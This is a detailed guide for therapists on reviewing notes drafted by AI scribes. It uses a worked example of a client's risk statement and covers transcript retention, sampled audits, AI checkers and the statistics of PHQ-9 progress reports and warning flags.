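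Some false content comes from outside the session. SimplePractice generates its drafts from the transcript and the client's previous progress note, so a grounding exercise from the earlier note could reappear in the new draft. A user of the scribe Blueprint, posting as Competitive Squirrel, complained that notes kept listing mindfulness and journaling that hadn't come up, and asked whether the program was taking them from the treatment plan. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but checking whether each listed exercise happened takes very little time, because therapists usually know whether they led it that day.

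### Trimming, saving and signing

Scribes tend to write too much. In several of the studies in *For the record*, clinicians spent less time on notes, but the notes grew longer. Kuhn advises trimming unnecessary words before signing, since they can bury the important lines. In therapy, trimming also protects privacy. For example, the next clinician doesn't need to know that K.'s sister was drinking on Sunday.

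The therapist then has to make sure the note they sign is the corrected version. SimplePractice warns that changes made in one browser tab don't appear in another until the user reloads the page. A therapist with two tabs open could correct the risk statement in one and still see the old version in the other. The client's name at the top is also worth checking. According to Abridge's *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment*, the software can't reassign a recording to a different appointment, so the clinician has to move the note by hand.

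Signing comes last because it can prevent further checks. On Modern Health, a mental health platform, the signature documents the therapist's "review and approval" and blocks further edits. On SimplePractice, signing also ends the therapist's access to the transcript.

### K.'s note after review

After these steps, K.'s note might read:

> **Data:** Client reports improved sleep, with three full nights this week. Sunday was bad. Takes sertraline "most days". When asked whether last month's thoughts that her family would be better off without her had returned, client looked at the floor for a while, then said, "Not like before. Sunday, a bit. I wouldn't do anything." Reports no drinking on Sunday, when her sister visited. Discussed what makes Sundays hard.
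>
> **Assessment:** Depressive symptoms improving (PHQ-9 score 10, down from 18 at first session). Some thoughts like those reported last month returned on Sunday; client says she would not act on them. Method and access to means not discussed.
>
> **Plan:** Client will keep a sleep diary and ring a friend on Sunday afternoons. Therapist will phone client tomorrow to ask more about Sunday, and will ask about missed tablets at the next session.

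The note quotes K.'s answer in full because anyone paraphrasing it would have to decide what "not like before" means. She may have meant that the thoughts were weaker, or only that they were different. The therapist can offer an interpretation in the Assessment, where readers expect one.

The sister's visit stays because it shows that K. wasn't alone all day. The phone call is an addition that neither K. nor the therapist mentioned in the session. The therapist decided on it after noticing the gap about method and means, and the note presents it as the therapist's own plan.

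The therapist can also check the risk statement against the PHQ-9, whose ninth item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. If K. had marked "not at all" and then said "Sunday, a bit" aloud, the therapist would want to record both answers and ask her about the difference.

This version is longer than the draft, because K.'s answer takes more words than "Denies suicidal ideation".

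### How long to keep the source

A transcript makes the fifth step much more reliable, but it contains an almost complete account of what K. said in confidence. Deleting it protects her from a data breach or a curious employee, but leaves the therapist with only memory and a few jotted facts to check the draft against.

Scribes usually delete the audio first. Berries deletes recordings in real time, and SimplePractice deletes them once it has a transcript, so in practice the choice is how long to keep the transcript. Villamagna's *How to configure transcript retention settings* describes Blueprint's settings, and Heidi's *Data Management vs Retention* and Mikata Health's *Data Retention* describe those of two other scribes.

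| When the vendor deletes the transcript | Vendors' stated practice | What the reviewer can use | Main legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as the draft exists | Blueprint's shortest setting | Memory and the key facts | No transcript to settle a dispute over what the client said |
| At sign-off or within days | SimplePractice: at sign-off or after 7 days, whichever comes first | Transcript until sign-off | A few days' exposure; no transcript if someone later disputes the note |
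| After weeks or longer | Berries: 30 days, or sooner by hand; Heidi: up to 90 days; Mikata Health: by default, as long as the customer uses the product; Blueprint: indefinitely, if the organisation chooses | Transcript during and after review | A subpoena or breach could expose the whole conversation |

Keeping material for a long time carries the most obvious legal risk. Kuhn warns that recordings, transcripts, drafts and metadata can all become relevant in litigation, even when they are not part of the clinical record. NovoPsych's *AI Policy Template for US Psychology and Mental Health Clinics* also notes that courts can subpoena AI notes and transcripts. A retained transcript would still mention the sister's drinking after the therapist had removed it from the note. A retained draft could show that the therapist corrected six errors, or that they signed the note without making any changes.

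Immediate deletion also has a legal drawback. If K. later disputed the note, neither she nor the therapist could use her recorded words as evidence. Losing that evidence would make it harder for a therapist to defend an accurate note or for a client to prove that a note was wrong. Once therapists expect a lawsuit, US law generally requires them to preserve relevant evidence, even if it is scheduled for deletion.

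For most therapists, short retention seems the best compromise. With SimplePractice, though, the therapist loses the transcript at the moment of signing. If K.'s therapist is unsure about "three nights" the next morning, it's too late to check. Upheal users can also set transcripts to delete automatically, but Glassman says in *Automatically deleting transcripts and sessions* that they remain recoverable for four days. Keeping the transcript until the next weekly session would be better still, since the therapist could then resolve any doubt with the client.

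Vendors may also keep copies that don't help the reviewer. SimplePractice told ClearHealthCosts that the transcripts it keeps to improve its product are de-identified and separated from the client, clinician and practice. It has opted new users in to this by default since 16 June 2026. The American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (2026) lists questions clinicians can ask a vendor, including how long it keeps data and whether users can delete or correct it.

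Therapists using SimplePractice can dictate a summary after the session instead of recording the client. The transcript then contains only the therapist's words and is quick to compare with the draft. A dictated summary can't correct the therapist's memory, but it exposes much less of the client's conversation than a recording would, and may be better suited to a session about abuse.

### The two minutes at stake

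Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. For a therapist with eight hourly sessions, the sum is simple:

**16 minutes ÷ 8 sessions = 2 minutes per session**

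Two more minutes of review per session would cancel the time saved. The adopters' documentation time presumably already included any reading and editing they did in the record system, so only those two minutes are left for more careful checking.

Other studies of medical clinicians report savings per appointment or note. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared scribe users with a control group. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians, and *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians.

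| Source | Time saved | Over eight sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 16 minutes |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* | 1.8 minutes per appointment | 14 minutes |
| *Beyond human ears* | Median of 2.6 minutes per appointment | 21 minutes |
| *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* | 0.5 minutes per note, against 0.3 for non-users | Under 2 minutes more than non-users |

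These figures apply only loosely to therapy. Rotenstein and colleagues studied physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but no psychologists, counsellors or social workers. At most of the sites, clinicians had chosen to use a scribe. A physician who sees a patient every twenty minutes writes 24 notes in eight hours, so a saving of 16 minutes comes to 40 seconds a note. If the saving depends on the number of notes, a therapist who writes eight a day would save only about five minutes.

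A therapist could also save more than two minutes a session. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes per eight hours, or about three and a half minutes per hourly session. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that the physicians who saved the most time had previously spent relatively long on documentation. The vast majority of physicians in that study believed they had saved time, whether or not their recorded time had fallen. The much larger saving that Kym Tolson described to NPR is one person's estimate.

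The full procedure might take five minutes for a note like K.'s, including the minute before opening the draft, but this is a guess because nobody seems to have timed it. A therapist who used to spend 15 minutes on a note would still save ten, while one who used to spend five on a short note would save nothing. Haimovich and Fazel sensibly recommend counting total review and correction time when judging a scribe. They also warn against automatically filling saved time with more appointments. A clinic that uses those 16 minutes to add a ninth client no longer has them for review.

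Haimovich and Fazel describe a randomised trial with 66 practitioners in which a scribe reduced both work exhaustion and time spent on notes. Even a therapist who saves no time with a scribe may prefer checking a draft to writing a note at night.

### Which items could get a lighter review

Therapists could save some of those five minutes by reading parts of the draft only once, for sense. These parts include the general list of topics discussed, the style, a questionnaire score that the system copied directly from the form, and probably "Client is engaged." The therapist should check the session length against the calendar, because American insurers pay for psychotherapy partly by the minute.

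Review should be graded this way because attention is limited. A therapist who tries to check every adjective against the transcript will probably give up after a few clients. Kuhn also favours targeted review, because a broad instruction to review the draft doesn't tell clinicians where errors are likely. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reports that scribes become less accurate as encounters become more complex, which suggests spending more time reviewing the note from a family session than one from a routine follow-up.

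Grading whole sessions is riskier, because a therapist who glances at the draft to decide how closely to review it can end up giving the lightest check to a note with the worst errors. K.'s draft reads like the record of a routine session because the scribe turned her answer about Sunday into a denial. The key facts are a safer guide, since the therapist wrote them before seeing the draft.

Error rates also vary between clients. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for white patients. He suspects similar problems with interpreters, atypical speech and some accents, although nobody has measured all of these in scribes. Giving every routine follow-up a light review could therefore leave more errors in some clients' records than in others'.

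Minor details such as K.'s missed tablets can also become important later. If the scribe uses each signed note to draft the next, it may repeat an error in one of them every week. Colorado's duty to review "any outputs" includes routine sessions.

Setting the level of checking by item holds up better against these objections than setting it by session. The therapist would read every line of every note once, and always check risk, medication, abuse, diagnosis and the plan against the key facts or the transcript. This might take two or three minutes after an uneventful session. It could take ten after a couples session with two similar voices, because any "she" in the draft might refer to the wrong person.

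## How a practice can check that review works

The record would show only a name, a date and a time, whether K.'s therapist followed all eight steps or signed the draft unread. A clinic manager who wants to know which happened needs other evidence, and so does a therapist who suspects they have started skimming.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time the note was open | That nobody had time to read it | Whether the person at the screen was reading |
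| Amount edited | How much the clinician changed | Whether the unchanged words are right |
| Version history | Which words changed, when, and who changed them | Whether anyone considered the rest |
| Sampled re-checks against the source | How often signed notes are wrong | Whether a correct note owes anything to review |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | How carefully they read when nobody is testing them |

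### Time logs, edits and versions

Apart from its headings, K.'s draft has 62 words, which take about 15 seconds to read. If the log shows that the note was open for four seconds, the therapist didn't read it there. Ten minutes is harder to interpret, because the therapist may have compared every line with the transcript or taken a phone call. Even time spent reading is weak evidence that the review works. The therapists who audited notes at Headway still spent about eight minutes on each one while some of their ratings shifted.

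Edit figures look more informative. Kang and Zhang (2026) report in *KnowBench* that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text drafted by software from Knowtex, the scribe company where both authors work. The figure covers more than a million signed notes in thirteen specialties, with psychology at 96.8% and psychiatry at 96.9%. Knowtex calculates the score by dividing the content clinicians kept by the content the software generated, so deleting or rewriting a word lowers it but adding one doesn't.

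If K.'s therapist had changed "four" to "three" and signed, they would have kept 61 of the draft's 62 words, or 98.4%, including "Denies suicidal ideation". Adding "I wouldn't do anything", which the draft omitted, would not have changed this retention score. A practice could see 98% retention if its drafts were good and its therapists read them closely, or if the drafts were bad and the therapists barely looked.

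Kang and Zhang acknowledge that "acceptance is not correctness". They also point out that their software reuses material from the previous signed note, so some of what clinicians kept was old text. They have withheld several related figures, including how much of the final notes the software wrote. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether clinicians accepted clinical content or template wording that they never intended to edit.

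The paper's best suggestion is to compare retention with the time spent on active review. High retention with almost no review time is a sign of rubber-stamping. The time log is good only for ruling out a proper reading, and this test uses it that way. But the paper gives no review times, so nobody outside the company can apply the test to the 97.99% retention figure.

A real review can result in few edits. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content in 24 AI-drafted reports. Their reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

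Editing habits also vary too much for a practice to set a normal range. In the University of California pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a note, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The pilot vendor's formula counted additions, so the 9% can't be compared with Knowtex's figure. Physicians left only 14.9% of notes unedited, although they found no problem in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. These two figures come from different sets of notes, but physicians probably edited many sound drafts for style.

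A change in how often a therapist edits drafts is more useful to track than the rate itself. If a therapist who used to edit nine notes in ten now edits one in ten, either the drafts have improved or the therapist has stopped reading them. The manager can find out which by comparing a few of the recent notes with their transcripts. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes to catch changes in vigilance early.

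A version history is better than a percentage because it shows which words changed. If the therapist replaced "Denies suicidal ideation" with K.'s own answer, they must have considered that line. If "Client will keep a sleep diary" is unchanged, the history doesn't show whether the therapist considered it. Histories from many notes also show what the software tends to get wrong. If therapists keep deleting grounding exercises, the practice can warn colleagues who have been leaving them in.

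### Re-checking a sample of signed notes

Checking whether signed notes are right requires comparing some of them with the source. In a review of six published evaluations of scribes in everyday use, Ekstrom accepted a structured audit against transcripts or reference notes as systematic evidence, but did not count a vendor's "note quality score" with no published scoring method as an assessment. A practice could sensibly apply the same rule.

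Suppose a second clinician compares 30 randomly chosen notes with their transcripts and finds no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If a share *p* of all the practice's signed notes had a serious error, the chance of drawing 30 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%**

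The practice can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of its notes have a serious error. Dividing three by the number of notes checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The times below assume 25 minutes to read each transcript.

| Notes checked, no serious error found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 4 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 12.5 hours |
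| 60 | 4.9% | 25 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 42 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 125 hours |

For a therapist with 25 sessions a week, a 10% rate would mean two or three seriously wrong notes a week. So 30 clean notes rule out a very high rate of serious errors but don't establish that review works. In the California pilot, 5.3% of drafts had an error that the physicians thought could cause serious harm. If a practice's drafts had the same error rate and its therapists corrected none of those errors, a sample of 30 notes would still contain none of them about one time in five.

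The 9.5% bound also holds only if the second clinician finds every serious error. If they find only two in three, the bound rises to about 14%. Finding one serious error among the 30 would raise it to about 15%, even if the second clinician missed none.

The practice has to define "serious" before anyone opens a note. When Fox and colleagues applied different standards to the same scribe notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, so a checker who decides case by case could arrive at almost any rate. The practice could start with the scale from the California pilot, which runs from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm), and count only errors rated 4 or 5.

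The practice also has to do the check while the transcript still exists. In SimplePractice, therapists lose the transcript when they sign the note, so the practice would have to compare the note with it after the therapist finishes reviewing but before they sign. The therapist shouldn't know beforehand which notes the practice will check. Because the checker reads what K. said in confidence, as few people as possible should do the checking.

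### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Auditing a sample of signed notes can miss poor review when the software makes few errors. If only one draft in 50 has a serious error, a sample of 30 signed notes will contain no serious errors slightly more often than not, even if nobody read them before signing. A practice can test the reviewers directly by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many they catch, as researchers did when they tested the 20 physicians on replies to patients.

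Planting errors in a real client's note would be reckless, because any that the therapist missed would enter the record. A role-play is safer. One colleague plays a client, the scribe drafts the note, someone else alters the draft, and the therapist reviews it at six in the evening with the day's other notes. Biro and colleagues recommend simulations like this to test whether a scribe's interface helps or hinders clinicians as they review drafts. They also warn that the record system limits what a scribe can display, so results from another clinic may not apply.

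Planting an omission is difficult. To build test notes for their study of AI checkers, Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 44% of the attempts failed, usually because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Anyone who deletes K.'s "I wouldn't do anything" from the Data paragraph should also remove any statement in the Assessment that she would not act on her thoughts.

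Small numbers limit this test as well. By the same formula, a therapist who catches all five planted errors could still be missing up to 45% of errors like them. Therapists who know about the test will probably also read more carefully than usual. The results are more useful for finding the kinds of errors people overlook than for identifying careless therapists.

### Links, highlights and forced answers

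Some software can help during review by linking each sentence in the draft to the passage it is based on, so the therapist can check a claim in seconds. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of hospital records, concludes that physicians may need access to the source to verify what the AI wrote.

However, links can also make a wrong statement more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When physicians thought none of the citations supported the AI, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25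 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23.

The groups were small, and the researchers didn't assign the perceived support at random. Perhaps the questions with convincing citations were harder. Medical literature is also a different kind of source from a transcript. But the same thing could easily happen with K.'s draft. If "Denies suicidal ideation" linked to "I wouldn't do anything", a hurried therapist might take the quotation as confirmation. The sentence that contradicts the draft, "Sunday, a bit", comes just before it, so a link should open the surrounding conversation as well as the matching words.

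A link also has to start from a sentence in the draft, so it can't reveal an omission. Highlighting can reveal one if the software marks the transcript as well as the note. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that marks summary sentences in red if the source may not support them, and source sentences in blue if they seem important but are missing from the summary. The program first needs at least 19 documents with known errors to set its thresholds so that it misses no more than a chosen share of errors. With that share set at 15%, it marked about 29% of the source sentences in a set of medical conversations. If it marked as much of a therapy transcript, the therapist would have about seven minutes of reading.

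Bedi and colleagues tested an earlier version of the marks with three clinicians, all co-authors, who completed 75 reviews of medical summaries, 37 of them with the marks. The clinicians detected 50.4% of omissions without the marks and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be chance. The paper's headline result is that coverage of omissions rose to 79.0% with no extra time, but this includes every omission that the software marked, whether or not the clinician responded to it.

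The edited summaries were no better with the marks. In an AI re-check of most of them, editing had cut omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the program. One reason may be that each review had about 25 blue marks, and fewer than one in five pointed to a true omission. Simpler prompts may work better, since a warning about one doubtful diagnosis is easier to act on than 25 marked sentences. Warnings beside AI recommendations did raise physicians' diagnostic scores in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial.

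Software can also block signing until the therapist has confirmed certain items, such as suicide risk. Ontario's auditor recommended requiring confirmation of the whole note. A box marked "I have checked the risk statement" would add little, because a therapist can tick it as automatically as they sign. A better design would have the therapist record risk as "present", "denied", "unclear" or "not discussed" before seeing the draft. K.'s therapist would probably choose "present" or "unclear", and the software could then flag the denial in the draft. This suggestion is an inference from the advice to reason independently before consulting AI, and it would add one question per session.

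### A second AI model as checker

A practice could also have a second AI model read the transcript and the note and report any problems. In August 2026 tests by Fox and colleagues, eight such designs usually distinguished a note with added or altered content from its intact copy (paired discrimination of 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance). They scored little better than chance when the error was an omission (0.50 to 0.63).

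Even those figures overstate how well the checkers would do in a practice, which has only one version of each note. When the checkers judged single notes, the best score-based design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the incomplete notes, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

Omissions are hard for a model to catch because they leave no words in the note to check. A model that reads "led client in a grounding exercise" can search the transcript for one, but nothing in the note prompts it to search for K.'s missing "I wouldn't do anything". Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by other researchers, which traces the problem to how language models work. A model weighs pieces of text against each other, and a gap isn't a piece of text. In the test, marking each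 place where text had been removed recovered much of the lost accuracy. Nobody can mark a real note this way without already knowing what is missing.

Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and having software optimise the prompt all failed to solve the problem. It helped to change the task so that the model first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the note say that K. would not act on her thoughts?"

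| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the reviewer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best scored design without a fact list | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate steps: list the facts, grade them, check each | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| One long prompt: list the facts, then check each | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The single prompt costs about five cents a note and catches more errors, but the therapist still has to locate them. The separate steps cost 45 cents a note and identify the missing fact, which the therapist can check at once. However, they are poor at spotting invented content, so a practice would also need an ordinary checker.

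Neither method justifies skipping human review. Suppose 18 of every 100 drafts have an omission, as the physicians in California found. The single prompt would flag about seven of those, along with five complete notes. About 11 of the 88 notes it passed would still have an omission, so passing the check lowers the chance of one only from 18% to about 13%.

Real notes are harder still to check. In a set of 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate steps flagged 22.4% of the notes that had no confirmed error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, because the earlier count had used a strict standard. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A practice would have to tune the check similarly on its own notes. None of the notes in the study came from therapy.

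Composo employees wrote the paper, and the company could profit from a better checker, but they also published a poor result for the one it already used in production, which scored 0.518 on omissions. They tested the software but did not measure whether clinicians who see its flags sign better notes, and the trial of CARE is a reason to doubt that those clinicians would.

### If the therapist works alone

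A therapist in solo practice has no manager or second reader and can't plant an error without knowing where it is, but they can still re-check one note a week. This would take perhaps half an hour a week, and they would reach 30 notes in about seven months. To choose notes at random, they could number the week's sessions and draw one after finishing all the reviews, if the transcripts still exist. If the software deletes transcripts at sign-off, the therapist would have to draw after reviewing each day's notes and before signing them.

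It's best to read the transcript first, list the facts that matter and then look for each one in the note. A therapist who starts with the note is likely to anchor on it again, which is how the error got through the first time. Fox and colleagues showed that this order helps software. It may help people less, since the physicians who reviewed replies to patients had no special trouble with omissions. But it requires no extra reading, because the therapist has to read both documents anyway.

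A practice can track errors in the AI's drafts with Taylor and colleagues' four-question survey, which covers misused, missing and invented content, and bias against vulnerable groups. Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds. A therapist who did this for a few notes a week, recording only the date, the type of error and its severity, would soon know which errors to check for most carefully. Vendors update their models often, so the therapist should start a new tally whenever the drafts change noticeably.

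Two therapists who practise alone could also test each other. Each would role-play a client for the other and alter the resulting draft note before handing it back. The sessions would be role-played, so no real client's words would leave either practice.

Without a colleague's help or a transcript, a therapist can search the month's signed notes for "denies suicidal ideation" and compare each result with the client's answer to the ninth question of the PHQ-9. If the client ticked "several days" on the form but the note records a denial, the client may have given two different answers, and the therapist should find out which is right.

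## How to review an AI analysis of a client's progress

Software that tracks a client's progress may draw on forms the client fills in, such as the PHQ-9, on therapy notes, or on both. The therapist has to know which before choosing how to check the result. The ninth PHQ-9 question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, can expose a false denial in a note because the client answers it without the AI scribe.

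| Product | What goes in | What comes out | What the reviewer needs to see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chart of questionnaire scores | The client's answers, with dates | A line, often with a label such as "improved" | Every score and gap, the answers to single questions, and the threshold for "improved" |
| Warning flag | The client's scores and the usual course of similar clients | "At risk" or "off track" | What counts as worsening, how often flags are right, and the scores behind this one |
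| Inferred symptoms or themes | Notes or transcripts | Statements such as "anxiety decreasing" | The passage behind each statement, and whether it comes from the session or from a drafted note |

A single sentence in an AI analysis can both describe data and draw an inference. According to the AI analysis of K.'s progress, her depressive symptoms had "declined steadily since session 3, with no suicidal ideation reported since then". The first half describes a chart and the second half is an inference from notes, so her therapist has to check them differently.

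### How large a change has to be

A person whose depression hasn't changed may still score 13 on the PHQ-9 on Monday and 11 on Wednesday. Reliable change is a change too large for this kind of measurement error to explain by itself. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, sets out the usual test, which Jacobson and colleagues introduced in 1984:

**standardised change = change in score ÷ (√2 × SD × √(1 − reliability))**

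The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores agree when nothing has really changed. The formula includes √2 because both the first and second scores contain error. If error were the only cause of the difference between them, 95% of results would fall between −1.96 and 1.96, so a result outside that range counts as a reliable change.

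For the PHQ-9, both inputs can come from the original validation study, *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001). 580 patients filled in the form at a clinic and answered the same questions by telephone within 48 hours, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84. The SD was 6.1 among the 41 patients with major depression, and combining the published figures for all 580 gives about 5.8, so 6 is a fair round number.

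- Error in one score: 6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points
- Error in the difference between two scores: √2 × 2.4 = 3.4 points
- Threshold for reliable change: 1.96 × 3.4 = 6.7 points

Since PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a client's score has to change by at least 7 points to count as reliable change. A fall from 16 to 11 gives 5 ÷ 3.4 = 1.5, which is not reliable change. The same fall takes the client from "moderately severe" to "moderate" on the questionnaire's severity scale, so software that reports only the labels would show an improvement that might be measurement error.

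K.'s score fell from 18 to 10, a standardised change of 2.4, which is reliable. Her improvement first passed the threshold for reliable change in session six, when she scored 11. She still hasn't recovered by the standard that *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) applied to 4,034 therapy patients in a British city. That standard requires both a reliable improvement and a final score below 10.

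### Why two programs can disagree about the same scores

The 6.7-point threshold depends on the reliability and SD used to calculate it, and other researchers have used different thresholds. England's public talking-therapy programme counts a change of 6 points or more as reliable, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*. The trial in *Web-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression in People With Diabetes Mellitus* used the same reliability of 0.84 but its own participants' SD of 5.34, which gives 5.9 points. Two other studies used much lower thresholds, 3.97 points in *A Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Internet-Delivered Intervention for Depressive Symptoms* and 3.45 in *What Next After MBSR/MBCT?*. A fall from 16 to 11 would count as reliable improvement only under those two lower thresholds.

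Part of the disagreement is about which kind of reliability to use. The 3.45-point threshold is based on internal consistency, which measures how well the nine answers agree with one another on a single occasion. Researchers like it because they need to give the questionnaire only once. Retest reliability is a better fit because the therapist is comparing scores from two occasions, but estimates of it vary. *Charting the course of depression care*, which pooled eight studies, estimates it at 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90).

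The choice of SD matters just as much. Saxon and colleagues' patients had an SD of 4.48 at their first session, partly because the study admitted only people above the cut-off for depression. By the last session some had recovered and others hadn't, and the SD was 6.93. The formula gives these thresholds:

| SD | Reliability | Threshold in points | Is a fall from 16 to 11 reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
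| 6 | 0.84 | 6.7 | No |
| 6 | 0.90 | 5.3 | No |
| 6 | 0.74 | 8.5 | No |
| 4.48 | 0.84 | 5.0 | Yes, just |
| 6.93 | 0.84 | 7.7 | No |

A vendor could defend using any of these thresholds. The reviewer needs to know which one the vendor uses and whether the vendor changed it during a client's treatment, but doesn't have to decide which is statistically best.

A change labeled "not reliable" may still be real, and Blampied calls such cases indeterminate. McAleavey, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that the index is insufficient or invalid for various purposes, and a 2023 supplement to that article applies the argument to the PHQ-9 with a threshold of 5.2 points. A measured change of 5 points falls just below that threshold, but there is a 97% chance that the client has truly changed in the direction measured, if nothing else is known about them. With the 6.7-point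 threshold, the chance is about 93%. If a client has truly changed by 5 points, a test with the 5.2-point threshold will detect the change only 48% of the time.

So a therapist shouldn't tell a client who has gone from 16 to 11 that nothing has happened. It would be accurate to say that the client is probably better, but that the scores aren't enough to be sure yet. Averaging two scores at the start and two at the end lowers the threshold from 6.7 points to 4.7, if the scores' errors are independent. A client who scored 16 twice and later 11 twice would then exceed the threshold, with a drop of 5 points.

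### Trends that appear by themselves

Clients with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, even if nothing has changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. An unusually high score is more likely than most to contain error that pushed it up, and the next score probably won't have the same error. Suppose a clinic's clients average 12 and one of them scores 20. With a reliability of 0.84, her expected score on a second form two days later is 12 + 0.84 × 8, or 18.7. Over several weeks the drop could be larger, because people often start therapy during a bad spell that would have eased somewhat anyway.

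A list of struggling clients can make supervision look more helpful than it was. If software picks the five clients whose symptom scores rose most last month, and the therapist discusses them in supervision, their average score will probably fall next month whether or not the supervision helped.

Apparent improvement can also be exaggerated. By the supplement's calculation, a client who has truly improved by 3.4 points on the PHQ-9, the size of a typical error in a difference score, passes the test for reliable change only 17% of the time. When they pass, the measured change averages 8.5 points, about 2.5 times the true one. The next score will then look like a relapse, and the therapist may search for a cause that doesn't exist.

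Missing scores cause a different problem, because clients who stop filling in forms are often not doing well. About 31% of Saxon and colleagues' patients didn't complete therapy, and they improved by about six points less than those who did, after adjustment for other factors. The average improvement across all patients was 6.8 points, but the service could have reported roughly 8.7 by leaving out those who quit.

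Software can also hide missing scores by filling them in. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted people with no final score as unchanged. Twelve of the 26 people in the treatment group were "unchanged" on a depression scale, but six of those had not completed the final form. The paper states this rule, but a progress chart may not state how it handles missing scores. If K. skipped the form after a bad Sunday, a chart that joins the neighbouring weeks with a straight line would show her scores falling steadily through the week her therapist should ask about.

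Running many tests also produces false trends. Each test for reliable change has a 5% chance of passing through measurement error alone, so if a program tests thirty clients who haven't changed, it will on average report a reliable change in one or two. If it tests twenty unrelated measures for one client, such as separate symptoms, speaking time and word counts, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Real measures overlap, which usually lowers that figure, but the program will display only the measure that passed.

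In K.'s report, for example, the software chose "since session 3" as the starting point after seeing the scores. This did no harm, because the scores fell even further from session 1. A reviewer should ask how many things the program looked at, and treat a surprising finding as something to check over the next few sessions.

### How often a warning flag is right

A program flags a client by comparing their scores with those of past clients. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* describes the usual method. Researchers fit a curve to the scores of many past clients, showing the average starting point and rate of change. The program gives a warning when a new client's score is worse than the curve predicts by more than a set amount.

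A program can therefore flag a client who is improving, but more slowly than most. Vendors may also define failure differently. *A Scoping Review of Amenable Patient-Specific Predictors of Treatment Failure* found no agreed definition. About a third of its studies defined failure as dropping out of treatment, a larger share defined it as too little improvement, and one used the reliable change index. A program trained to treat dropout as failure might flag a client who is getting better and about to leave.

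Even with a clear definition, most flags can be wrong. Suppose 8% of clients are getting worse. Oasi and Werbart (2020), in *Unsuccessful Psychotherapies*, cite a range of 5% to 10%. Suppose also that the program flags 80% of those who are worsening (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 85% of those who aren't (its specificity). These two figures are assumptions. Among 1,000 clients, the results would be:

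| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting worse | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Not getting worse | 138 | 782 | 920 |
| Total | 202 | 798 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 202 flags, or 32%, are correct. The rate is low because so few clients are getting worse, not because the program is especially bad. The 15% of other clients it flags by mistake outnumber the 80% of worsening clients it flags correctly. A therapist with thirty clients would see about six flags, two of them correct.

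The PHQ-9 itself produces many false positives when clinicians use it to look for major depression. In Kroenke and colleagues' sample, 7% of patients had the disorder. A score of 9 or more identified 95% of them and correctly excluded 84% of the rest, but only 31% of the patients who scored that high had major depression.

A therapist therefore can't judge how far to trust a flag from a vendor's advertised "80% sensitivity" alone, because that also depends on the share of clients who are getting worse. In a clinic where 20% were getting worse, the same program's flags would be right 57% of the time.

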